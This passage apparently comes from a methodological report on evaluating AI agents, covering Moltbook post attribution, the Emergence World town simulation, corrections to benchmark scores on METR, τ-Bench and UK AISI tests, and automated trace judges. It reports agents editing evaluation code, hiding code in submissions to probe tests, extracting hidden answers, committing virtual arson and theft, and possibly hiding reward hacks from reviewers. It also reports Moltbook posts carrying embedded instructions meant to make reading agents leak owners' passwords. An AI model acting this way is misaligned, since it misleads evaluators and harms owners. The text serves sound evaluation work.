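Li's study is good evidence that a few operators flooded the site with comments and that most frequent posters didn't keep to a simple timetable. It can't show how many posts humans wrote. To determine whether a human wrote a particular post, an evaluator would need the trace from the owner's machine, showing the heartbeat that triggered the agent, everything the owner had written to it beforehand, and the tool call that submitted the text. The evaluator would then match the call to Moltbook's record of the request. For the viral posts of January,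 even a matching record would be weak evidence, because outsiders could edit the site's database at the time.

### Five simulated towns

Researchers who run the whole environment can record who does what. The company Emergence AI did this in its simulation Emergence World. The paper *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation and a first study from May. Ten agents lived in each of five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. They had over 120 tools for moving around, talking, writing a diary, publishing blog posts, paying each other and voting. They could also punch each other, steal and burn down buildings, although the rules prohibited this.

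The five towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions but used different models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each ran all the agents in one town, and the fifth town used a mixture of the four. An agent died if its energy ran out or if the others voted to remove it. All ten agents survived in both the Claude and Gemini towns, three survived in the mixed town, and none survived in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns.

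Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report one representative run. They say that the general pattern was the same each time but the numbers varied, and that the study isn't meant to rank models. The headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) nevertheless called Claude "the safest" and said that Grok had committed 180 crimes.

In one of the towns, an agent called Mira voted for its own removal. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account of the study, says that Mira cast "the decisive vote" after governance and relationships had broken down. In a diary entry quoted there, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Emergence AI presents this as an agent "voluntarily participating in its own termination".

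Retellings have misdescribed how the agent Mira was removed. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) lists "self-deletion" among the agents' harmful behaviours, next to arson and theft. By Emergence AI's account, Mira and other agents voted for a proposal to remove Mira, and the system then carried out the removal.

The company doesn't say in its account which town held the vote, and the research paper doesn't include the vote. If it happened in one of the five reported runs, it must have been in the Grok town or the mixed town, where Mira ran on Gemini. The Claude and Gemini towns kept all their agents, and nobody voted in the GPT-5-mini town. A reader can't be sure which company's model cast the vote, or whether it would do so again in another run.

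### A vote is a tool call

Agents in Emergence World vote by calling a tool with a proposal number and their choice. The tool only records the vote. Everything that follows depends on rules and software that the designers supplied.

A proposal passes when at least 70% of the agents support it, and the proposer's support counts automatically. In a town of ten agents, a proposal therefore needs support from six agents besides the proposer. A separate language model, the Town Hall Administrator, then carries out the decision. It can change the town's constitution, add a tool, or create or remove an agent. The agents can't see the administrator, and it acts only on proposals.

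The designers decided what a vote would do. If they had made votes advisory, Mira's vote would have removed nobody. If they had connected the tool to a company's payment system, the same tool call could have moved real money. A vote's power is therefore a permission, and it belongs in the inventory of what the agent was given.

A recorded decision can also fail to take effect. Agents in the mixed town proposed creating a new resident called Lux, and the Town Hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared in the list of residents. Anyone who read only the votes and the proposal's status would have wrongly counted an eleventh agent.

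The instructions also affect how agents vote. The town's constitution makes voting a duty and silence a violation, so an agent's vote doesn't show that it wanted to influence the decision. The agents' prompt also instructs them to weigh proposals critically and not to "simply vote 'for' everything". Mira's role was to run social experiments on the other agents and publish the results. Mira's vote for its own removal might have been another experiment, and a dramatic diary entry would suit that role too.

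The word "decisive" also needs care because if a proposal needs seven supporters and gets exactly seven, every vote was necessary, and the last to vote is no more responsible than the first. Mira's vote decided the outcome only if no other agent would have supplied the missing support later. The number of votes needed is also uncertain. The constitution requires 70% of all agents, while Akkil and colleagues write elsewhere that the eligible agents who are present vote. With six agents alive and four in the town hall, a proposal would need five votes under the first rule and three under the second.

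### Tracing a vote to an intention

Several different claims can be made about Mira's vote, and each one needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Records or tests needed |
|---|---|
| Mira knew what the vote would do | The full prompt for that turn, the text of the proposal, and whatever Mira had read about removal |
| Mira chose its own removal in particular | Its votes on other proposals, and reruns in which the proposal names another agent |
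| Mira voted for the reason in its diary | The time of the diary entry, and reruns without the events that it mentions |
| Mira's vote decided the outcome | The eligible voters, the order of the votes, and the threshold that the software applied |
| The vote led to the removal | The administrator's trace, and the list of residents before and after |
| The removal was final | Whether the designers kept a saved copy of the agent, and who could restore it |

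An evaluator would learn the most about intention from the reruns. Suppose the evaluator restores the town to the moment before the vote and runs Mira's turn 40 times, and Mira votes for its own removal in 30 of them. The evaluator then repeats the runs, changing only the name in the proposal to another agent's. If Mira supports that removal in 29 of 40 runs, it was probably inclined to approve removals in general, and its own name made little difference. If it supports that removal in only 8, the model treats its own case differently under these conditions.

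Even the second result wouldn't show that Mira wanted to die in the sense that a person might. Mira was told in its prompt that it would "die" without energy and that its goal was to live, thrive and find fulfilment. A model given such a prompt is likely to write about its removal in terms of death and agency. To see how much the wording affects the votes, the evaluator could rerun the test with removal described as "ending this session" and compare the results.

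Akkil and colleagues say they have released the prompts and the logs of votes, proposals and tool calls for the representative runs. If Mira's vote is in those logs, an outsider could check the order of the votes and the time of the diary entry. The reruns would require the simulation and the same model versions, which the models' developers may withdraw.

Akkil and colleagues found that agents often offered each other credits or favours for votes, with about 25 such offers in the Grok town alone. To confirm a purchase, the researchers looked for the offer, the payment and the matching vote in separate records. They could confirm only two trades across all five towns. One was a swap of votes with no payment, and in the other the recipient publicly refused the deal and returned the credits. They also found five offers in the Grok town of bribes to harm or pressure a third agent, but they found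 no bribe in any town that was both paid and acted on.

The records show that agents in the Grok town kept proposing corrupt deals but almost never completed them. Someone who read only the messages would have described the town as thoroughly corrupt. A company that plans to let agents negotiate would want to know both that they make such offers and that these particular agents rarely followed through.

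### How posts and votes influence other agents

A reliable record of a post or vote shows that a system wrote that text or made that choice under the prompts and conditions it was given. This is enough to compare models. In the Claude town, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. In the GPT-5-mini town, agents made proposals but never voted, although the constitution required agents in both towns to vote. Only the models differed, and Akkil and colleagues saw the same general pattern in repeated runs, so the models very probably behave differently in this simulation.

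Some of the apparent agreement in the 98% figure may come from the counting rule. Proposals passed automatically once enough agents had supported them, and the Claude town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, close to the six that each one needed. If voting ended when a proposal passed, up to three agents never had the chance to object.

Posts and votes can also change what other agents do, whether or not any intention lies behind them. After the Town Hall marked the Lux proposal as implemented, the surviving agents in the mixed town spent several days preparing for a resident who didn't exist. They passed a protocol for welcoming it, and two of them published a letter to it.

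Agents may react more strongly to each other's actions than to their words. Kade, an agent running on Claude, broke no rules in the Claude town. In the mixed town, an agent called Flora set fire to dozens of buildings and twice burned down both Kade's home and the library. Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent adopts the norms of those around it.

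Retaliation would explain Kade's behaviour equally well. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so the comparison doesn't show how it would have reacted there. Emergence AI says it isn't making causal claims about the models. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by rerunning the mixed town with Flora's fires aimed only at other agents' homes. If Kade still began stealing from agents that had done nothing to it, that would be much better evidence that it had picked up the habit from its neighbours.

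On Moltbook, agents responded to posts but rarely got into conversations. Li found that 94% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second agent commented on one of the first's posts only about 1% of the time. Posts from accounts with irregular timing averaged 24 comments, compared with 15 for posts from accounts with regular timing. If people ran the irregular accounts, they were better than agents at getting agents to respond.

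*When Agents Talk* reports that people got around Moltbook's verification to publish spam and posts with embedded instructions, which are meant to make any agent that reads them do something its owner never asked for. Moltbook's records can show that an agent replied to such a post. An evaluator would need that agent's trace and the records of the other systems it could reach to find out whether it also obeyed the instructions, for example by sending someone its owner's passwords.

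## Correcting success rates by reading the runs

A benchmark run ends in a score. An evaluator who reads the traces can find many of the undeserved passes and failures and correct the success rate. But each correction requires a choice about what to count, and that choice can change the result more than twentyfold on one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress.

### Why scores come out too high or too low

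A score is too high when the agent produced the right output without doing the intended task. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from published studies of traces. Agents taking security tests found blog posts about the challenges that contained the secret strings they were supposed to extract. Web-browsing agents opened the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face. Some agents reproduced a figure by reading a text file instead of running the scripts, and others edited the evaluation code so that it always reported success.

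Scores can also be too low for mundane reasons. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A scoring bug in HCAST, one of the sources of METR's tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

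| Cause | Effect on score | Sign in the trace | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer looked up | Too high | The agent opens a page or file containing the answer shortly before it submits | Recount as a failure, or block the source and rerun |
| Reward hacking | Too high | Edits to the tests or scoring code, or output that fits only the test cases | Recount as a failure |
| Faulty grader | Either | The score doesn't match the final environment state | Repair the grader and regrade every run |
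| Broken or missing tool | Too low | Different agents get the same error whatever they type | Repair the tool and rerun the task for every agent |
| Refusal or provider block | Too low | A stock apology or a policy warning in place of an attempt | Count separately, and rerun without the block if possible |
| Early stopping | Too low | The agent gives up or asks for help with most of its budget left | Keep as a failure of this configuration, and rerun with better prompts to test capability |
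| Ambiguous task | Too low | Agents follow different but reasonable readings of the instructions | Rewrite and rerun, or exclude the task for every agent |
| Small budget | Too low | The run hits its limit while the agent is still making progress | Rerun with a larger budget and report both results |

Recounting is enough if the trace and the final environment state already show whether the agent did the task. If something outside the agent stopped it, the trace can't show what would have happened next, so the evaluator has to repair the problem and run the task again. The evaluator should exclude a task only as a last resort, when nobody can repair it, and should then remove the successes on that task as well as the failures.

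The signs in the table are reasons to read a run more closely. An agent that opens a blog post may be looking up a general technique, and one that searches for a leaked answer may not find it. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first comparing how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If nearly all the reward hacking happens in runs that failed anyway, it has barely inflated the score.

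An evaluator who reads only the failures will mostly find reasons to raise the score. Suppose an agent passes 240 of 400 runs, a success rate of 60%. The evaluator reads random samples of both groups and finds that 10% of the passes were reward hacks and 10% of the failures were grading errors. The corrected rate is

(240 × 0.90 + 160 × 0.10)/400 = 58%.

Correcting only the failures would have raised the rate to 64%, and correcting only the passes would have lowered it to 54%.

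Reruns can bias the result in a similar way. If an agent has a 50% chance of success and the evaluator reruns every failure once, the measured success rate rises to 75% even though the agent hasn't improved. The evaluator therefore needs to decide beforehand which faults justify a rerun, and rerun every attempt they affected, including those that passed.

Raising the budget is a different case because there may be no natural point at which to stop. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which security agents' performance kept improving by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the tokens they used. A score on such a test means little without the budget. A time limit can also make two similar agents look very different, since the slightly more efficient one may finish just before the limit stops the other.

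### Refusals and resignation in 6,390 transcripts

UK AISI's full case study gives more detail on the refusals and early stopping behind some of the failures in its security tests. The nine models, from two unnamed developers, are labelled A1 to A4 and B1 to B5. Each model made ten attempts at each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to find a hidden string, the flag, by analysing or breaking into a program. The agents could run Python and shell commands, use two other tools to take programs apart, and submit unlimited guesses. An attempt ended when the agent found the flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens.

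The models date from February 2024 to May 2025, so their scores are of little interest now. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. The causes of failure are more useful because they can occur with any model.

**Refusals.** The researchers first noticed a problem when they looked at transcript lengths. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered these refusals into the flag-submission tool, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A grader that only compared submissions with the correct flag would have recorded tens of thousands of wrong guesses.

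UK AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it hadn't attempted. Suppose an agent refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 21 of the other 70. Counting refusals as failures gives a success rate of 21%, and leaving them out gives 30%. If the agent had attempted every task, its success rate could have been anywhere from 21% to 51%. The 30% is a good estimate only if the refused tasks were about as hard as the others, which is doubtful if the agent tends to refuse the more dangerous and difficult ones.

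The case study attributes both the provider's policy warnings (in 31% of transcripts) and the 10% refusal rate to one model, B5. The shorter summary on the AI Security Institute's website attributes similar figures to two different agents and leaves out B4's refusals. A warning can appear in a transcript without having ended the attempt. If the warning did end it, the failure is evidence about the provider's safeguards. That may be reassuring about what ordinary customers can do with the model, but not about what the developer's staff or someone who stole the weights could do.

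**Resignation.** Other agents began a task and later stopped trying. As a task went on, A1, B2 and B3 wrote longer messages and made fewer tool calls. In 20% to 60% of their messages on a sample of ten unsolved tasks, B1, B2 and B3 said the task was impossible with the information provided, asked for more information or told the user what to do.

Giving up is harder to interpret than refusing. An agent that often gives up on solvable tasks is less useful, so the failure should count against that configuration, though the agent may still have the skills to finish if someone tells it to continue. Giving up may also be an accurate judgement that a task is beyond the agent. In one farewell message, A1 blamed its failure on missing program files. An evaluator could check this by looking for the files in the agent's environment. If they were missing, the environment was broken and the task needs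 a rerun. Otherwise, the agent failed to find them, and the failure should stand.

B1, B2 and B3 left the required tool call out of more than a quarter of their messages. Each time, the scaffold sent a message asking the agent to continue, which took up room the agent needed for its work. UK AISI suggests that better instructions might raise the rate of tool calls, but the study didn't test whether the agents would then have solved more tasks. Two of developer A's reasoning models also did very little written reasoning, even though the researchers had set it to "high". Evaluators should investigate such mismatches before they publish a score as the best a model can do.

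UK AISI acknowledges that its automated scanner covered only some of the transcripts, checked messages one at a time and excluded tool calls and reasoning. The study therefore identifies real faults but doesn't provide a corrected success rate for each model. Calculating those rates would require rerunning the tests with different prompts, another scaffold or access to the models without safeguards.

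### How one corrected run changes pass^k

The 55% that UK AISI reports for the newest models is the share of tasks solved at least once. This is a reasonable measure if a single success would be dangerous. A company that wants an agent to serve customers needs to know how often it succeeds every time, which pass^k estimates. Kirgis and colleagues calculate it as

pass^*k* = (1/*T*) Σ C(*c*ᵢ, *k*)/C(*n*ᵢ, *k*),

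where *T* is the number of tasks, *n*ᵢ is the number of attempts at task *i* and *c*ᵢ is the number that succeeded. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For each task, the formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded.

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts and *k* is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them contain only successes. The task's pass^5 is 56/252, or about 0.22. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power would give 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33. That method overestimates pass^5 on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

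Pass^k is very sensitive to individual grading errors.

| What the evaluator finds in the ten traces | Successes | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to correct | 8 of 10 | 56/252 ≈ 0.22 |
| One failure was a grading error | 9 of 10 | 126/252 = 0.50 |
| One success was a reward hack | 7 of 10 | 21/252 ≈ 0.08 |
| One failure was due to a broken tool and can't be rerun | 8 of 9 | 56/126 ≈ 0.44 |

Each correction changes the ordinary success rate by no more than 10 percentage points, but pass^5 can more than double or fall by over half. A fault that affects every attempt at a task has an even larger effect, because the agent then scores zero on that task however capable it is.

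### The faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues found faults of this kind in half of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, the customer-service benchmark they also used to measure how easily agents give in to persistent customers. They used runs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark compares the agent's actions with a "gold" answer, a list of the actions that the task's author considers correct.

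They suspected three kinds of fault. The airline's simulated database might give the agent wrong information, the gold answer might contradict the policy the agent had to follow, or the simulated customer's instructions might be so vague that the conversation went in a direction the author hadn't intended.

The researchers started with tasks on which fewer than 5% of all attempts succeeded and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. The second pattern is a useful clue because, if the gold answer breaks the written policy, an agent that follows the policy carefully will fail, while a careless one may pass. They used these tasks to write a rubric, then asked two language models to decide whether each submission should have counted as correct. The models saw the full prompt, the trace, the agent's submission and the gold answer, but not the score. The researchers then checked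 each question by hand.

They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the gold answer was inconsistent with the policy; in eight, the instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, the database or the grading had an error. Removing these tasks raised the models' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The average success rate rose from 20.8% on all 50 tasks to 40.0% on the 25 that remained after the exclusions. By itself, this is weak evidence for Kirgis and colleagues' claim that the original test missed about half of the agents' capability. The two averages imply that the agents averaged only about 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks, and removing half of the tasks roughly doubles any average if the agents score almost zero on that half. The increase would have been the same if the excluded tasks had been fair but extremely hard.

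The case for the correction therefore depends on the researchers' reading of the tasks. This reading is fairly strong evidence because other people can check whether a policy contradicts a gold answer. Cuadron and colleagues had also reported many of the same faults in 2025, which Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their analysis.

### Whether excluding tasks biases the result

An evaluator who chooses which tasks to exclude after seeing the scores can bias the estimate without intending to. Suppose a benchmark has 50 sound tasks, and an agent always solves 20 and always fails 30. The evaluator reviews only the 30 failures and wrongly excludes six of them as faulty. Each exclusion raises the agent's score, which ends up at 20/44, or 45%, instead of the correct 40%.

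This kind of review can miss faults that make tasks too easy. If the right response to a customer is to refuse a refund, and the grader checks only that the database hasn't changed, an agent that does nothing will pass. A reviewer looking for suspiciously low scores wouldn't find that fault. Kirgis and colleagues set out to learn whether the benchmark underestimated agents, so their search was better suited to finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them.

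Even if every exclusion is correct, removing the faulty tasks may leave an easier benchmark, because policy contradictions and ambiguous instructions are probably more common in complicated tasks. When METR (2026) revised its own set of tasks in January, it said the revision slightly changed "the quantity being estimated" but was worth making for a better test.

Excluding the 25 faulty tasks from τ-Bench Airline could bias the average pass^5 in either direction. If those tasks were repaired, the average over all 50 tasks would be 20% if the agents failed every repaired task and 70% if they solved them all every time. The 40% average on the remaining 25 tasks is correct for the full benchmark only if the repaired tasks are about as hard as the others. With only 25 tasks, any single agent's score is also very uncertain. For an agent that scores 40% and either always or never succeeds at each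 task, an approximate 95% interval for pass^5 on similar tasks is 21% to 59%.

Evaluators can limit these problems in several ways:

- They can write the criteria for a faulty task before looking at any scores, and have someone who hasn't seen the scores apply them.
- They can review every task, or at least a random sample of those that agents pass easily.
- They can look for faults using one group of agents and report corrected scores for another. METR does something similar when it adjusts a scaffold on a small set of development tasks before testing the agent on a separate, larger set.
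- They can repair tasks and rerun them instead of excluding them, which costs more but keeps the original range of difficulty.
- They can publish the scores before and after the correction, with the reason for each exclusion.

### How reward hacking changes METR's time horizon

To estimate time horizons, METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time *t* that a task takes a person. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

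*P*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer and *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the predicted chance is exactly one half when *t* equals *h*.

A few long tasks can have a large effect on the time horizon *h*. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 40% of attempts at 16-hour tasks. A curve through these two points gives a time horizon of about 8.5 hours. If another 20% of the 16-hour attempts were reward hacks and the evaluator counted them as successes, the success rate on 16-hour tasks would rise to 60% and the time horizon to about 50 hours. The 50-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest tasks in this example take 16 hours.

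METR looks for reward hacks with language models, keyword searches and manual reading. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. Reward hacking is common enough on long tasks to matter. METR's progress report for March to June 2026 mentions apparently successful runs on long tasks in which the agent had cheated, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the share of such runs at 16% or more for tasks over eight hours.

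METR normally counts cheating as failure. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 5.7 hours under this rule, and about 13 hours when cheating counted as success. METR added GPT-5.4 to its public measurements on 10 April 2026, but these two figures should be treated with caution because Smith's article is AI-generated, relies on results shared by an unnamed observer, and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work without help.

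The evidence is much better for a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) published its own estimates under three rules in its June assessment of the model.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.4, according to Smith | GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR | 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | About 5.7 hours | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | Not given | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
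| Counts as success | About 13 hours | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven full-time working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task prohibits. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

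Discarding the runs in which an agent cheated can bias its success rate. Suppose an agent has three honest successes, three honest failures and four reward hacks in ten attempts. Its success rate is 30% if hacks count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and 50% if the evaluator discards them. The 50% figure is accurate only if the agent, without cheating, would have done as well in the four hacked attempts as in the other six. The true rate is closer to 30% if the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, but it could be higher than 50% if the agent cheats whenever it sees an easy opening, including on tasks it could have solved. The evaluator can distinguish these cases only by rerunning the tasks with the loophole closed.

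For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's revised set take a person eight hours or more, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five take 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set, and both of the higher estimates are well above that limit.

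How cheating is scored can change which model appears to be ahead. If cheating counts as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate is close to the 12 hours that Metavert gives for Claude Opus 4.6 and below the 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, but if it counts as success, the estimate is far above both. The ranking with cheating counted as failure is also uncertain, because The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview, which overlaps most of GPT-5.6 Sol's interval.

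Other choices in the method matter much less. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That stability applies to errors in the human times, but counting hacks as successes would also make progress look faster if newer models cheat more than older ones.

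Because its time-horizon estimate was so uncertain, METR relied on other evidence to judge the risk. Benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend led METR to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. This conclusion is reasonable, but it depends more on OpenAI's information than a successful measurement would have.

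METR also warns that finding fewer problems in future models would not necessarily be good news, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. If a model hides its reward hacks better, reviewers will count more of them as genuine successes, and its corrected time horizon will rise. METR adds that the cheating rate can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so a different rate in a new test may not mean the model has changed.

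### Whether better benchmarks would be enough

One could object that reading traces is needed only because the tests were badly made. Checking the gold answers in τ-Bench Airline would have revealed that half of the tasks were faulty, without anyone having to read traces. A repaired benchmark also helps everyone who uses it later, whereas each new model produces new traces that someone has to read.

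Kirgis and colleagues accept that this is right in theory, but reply that even careful authors can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and success becomes harder to define. The experience with GPT-5.6 Sol supports their view. METR had run earlier models on the same tasks, reviewed their traces for cheating and fixed problems, but the new model still cheated often enough to make the measurement unusable.

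Someone has to find a loophole before anyone can close it, and evaluators often find one by reading a run in which an agent used it. Better benchmarks can reduce this reading, however. A random check of a few dozen traces may be enough for short tasks in a sealed environment with a grader that many agents have already tested. Long tasks with internet access need much more reading.

For some important tasks, no one can write a perfect grader. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of METR's November update that relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of the new tasks asked models to design AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and found none useful. People who judge such work also need to check how the agent produced it, for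 example whether the results it reports for its new test came from actual runs.

### When a success by any route counts

A second objection is that an agent that reaches the goal by a route the evaluator didn't expect has still shown that it can reach the goal, and a person who did the same might get credit for ingenuity. On this view, evaluators shouldn't dictate methods, and they can test for risky behaviour separately.

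Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses a test with real use. A benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. An agent that succeeds by finding the answer key in a test folder won't have one in a customer's project, and a success that depends on a flaw in the test may disappear after a small change to the scaffold or environment.

The reply is convincing for most claims about skill, but the objection holds when the claim is about the outcome itself and the agent could take the same route outside the test.

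| Claim | Does success by an unintended route support it? |
|---|---|
| An attacker could use the agent to get into this type of server | Yes, if real servers have the same weakness |
| The agent can get past the restrictions in this test environment | Yes, because getting past them is the ability in question |
| The agent can write a program that takes an expert 12 hours | No, if it extracted the expected answer |
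| Software companies can use the agent's code | Only if the code is also good enough to keep |
| The agent can do the job within the customer's rules | No, if the route broke a rule |

In security tests, an unintended solution should often count as a success. An agent that steals data through a flaw the evaluator overlooked has still stolen the data, and recounting that run as a failure would understate the danger. Looking up the flag in a blog post is different, because an attacker couldn't find a real target's secrets that way.

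In ordinary work, an agent's result can pass the grader without satisfying the person who wanted the work done. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, in which the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. An agent can produce such solutions without cheating, but they show only that it can make the tests pass, not that it can repair software to a professional standard.

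A single run can therefore count differently for different claims. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the hidden source code, it showed that it could find and use a weakness in its environment, but not that it could do the software task. An evaluator can record that run as a failure when estimating its software skills and as a success when assessing how well it gets around restrictions.

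## Reading thousands of traces with automated judges

METR's reviewers can read the runs behind one disputed score, but nobody can closely read every trace from a test with thousands of attempts. Evaluators use an automated judge, which many researchers call a scanner, for most of the reading. The judge is a language model or program that labels traces according to a written rubric. It makes mistakes, so evaluators have to measure its error rates before they can say how often a behaviour occurred.

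### Seven steps from a question to a result

Dubois and colleagues set out a procedure with seven steps, and illustrate it with the unexpectedly low scores in their Cybench test.

The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the scores. They also recorded the context needed to interpret the traces, such as the agents' tools and budget. The agents' instructions described the tasks as cybersecurity challenges but didn't explicitly mention an evaluation.

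The database contains 1,247 traces from four models across several security tests, with scores and other details in a common format. It excludes empty and incomplete runs. Excluding incomplete runs is risky when the topic is refusal, because a refusal or a provider's block can end a run early. It is safer to record why each excluded run stopped.

Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a varied sample, including runs that hit a limit, suspiciously short successes, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They noticed refusals in some low-scoring runs, so they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways and newer models word refusals differently from older ones. Such a search would miss an agent that refuses by writing "I'd leave this server alone", and would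 wrongly flag one that writes "sorry, wrong folder" and carries on.

The researchers narrowed the question "Can I trust this evaluation?" to "Are task failures due to refusals?" and listed the signs to look for. An agent may refuse directly, in explicit language, or indirectly, for example by changing the subject or doing something only loosely related to the task.

**Judge design.** They gave a language model four categories. The last column below suggests how an evaluator could treat a failed run in each.

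| Category | Definition | Treatment of a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | The agent earnestly tries to solve the task | Evidence about ability |
| Partial refusal | The agent shows some refusal but makes meaningful progress | Read the trace to see whether the refusal cost it the task |
| Indirect refusal | The agent avoids the task without explicitly refusing | Rerun with different prompts |
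| Critical refusal | The agent refuses persistently and never attempts the task | No evidence about ability |

The judge read whole traces because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early runs on ten traces and then ten more, the judge sometimes carried on with the security task instead of labelling the trace, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to make its job clearer.

**Validation.** A researcher labelled 400 traces by hand to check the judge. The judge chose the same label as the researcher, out of the four, on 99.0% of traces. In detecting whether the agent refused, it had an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines the share of flagged traces that are real refusals with the share of real refusals that the judge flags, and its maximum is 1.

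These figures need some caution. The paper names GPT-5 as the judge but then gives results for Sonnet 4. It also describes the validation set as 25% of the data, although 400 is about 32% of 1,247. After reviewing the results, the researchers broadened one definition and compared the new judge with the same validation set, so that set was no longer an independent test. A model could still plausibly recognize refusals well, since most are fairly obvious to a reader.

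The broader definition of "indirect refusal" also changed what the judge measured, because it included agents that gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable. It could therefore cover an agent that correctly reported a broken environment, which isn't a refusal.

The researchers counted refusals for each model, and suggest rerunning the affected tasks or testing whether some tasks provoke more refusals than others. Kirgis and colleagues recommend calculating a risk ratio, the success rate in runs with a given behaviour divided by the success rate in runs without it. If agents succeed in 10% of runs with a refusal and 40% of runs without one, the ratio is 0.25. Harder tasks could lead to both more refusals and more failures, so refusals may not cause the whole difference.

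### Designing a judge for questions about autonomy

A judge can often recognize a refusal from one message, but to tell whether an agent worked alone, it usually has to read entries far apart in the trace. In the bakery trace, a judge that read only entry 8 would see the agent upload a page but miss the owner's confirmation of the address in entry 7.

Reading the whole trace avoids this mistake, but language models tend to overlook details in the middle of long inputs. An evaluator can combine the two approaches by having the judge first go through the trace in overlapping segments and list every human message, approval, restart and change of permission. The judge then reads that list alongside the original entries and labels the run as a whole.

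Judges sometimes report content that isn't in the trace, so Dubois and colleagues advise making them cite the relevant entries. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026), a requirement counts as satisfied only if the model cites a supporting entry, and ordinary software rejects claims without a valid citation. A person still has to check that the entry supports the claim.

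Citations don't help much with the claim that nobody intervened, because the trace has no entry for something that didn't happen. The judge can instead list every human message in the trace and explain why each one wasn't help. A program can then check the list against the trace for missing messages.

The judge also needs the task's rules. Without them, it can't determine whether the owner's login was part of the agreed setup or extra help, or whether an agent's shortcut was the intended solution.

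An "other" category with a required explanation can reveal kinds of help that the rubric's author didn't expect. For example, a rubric that lists only approvals, corrections and hints doesn't cover an engineer restarting a crashed server halfway through a run. If several traces are marked "other" for the same reason, the evaluator can add a category for it.

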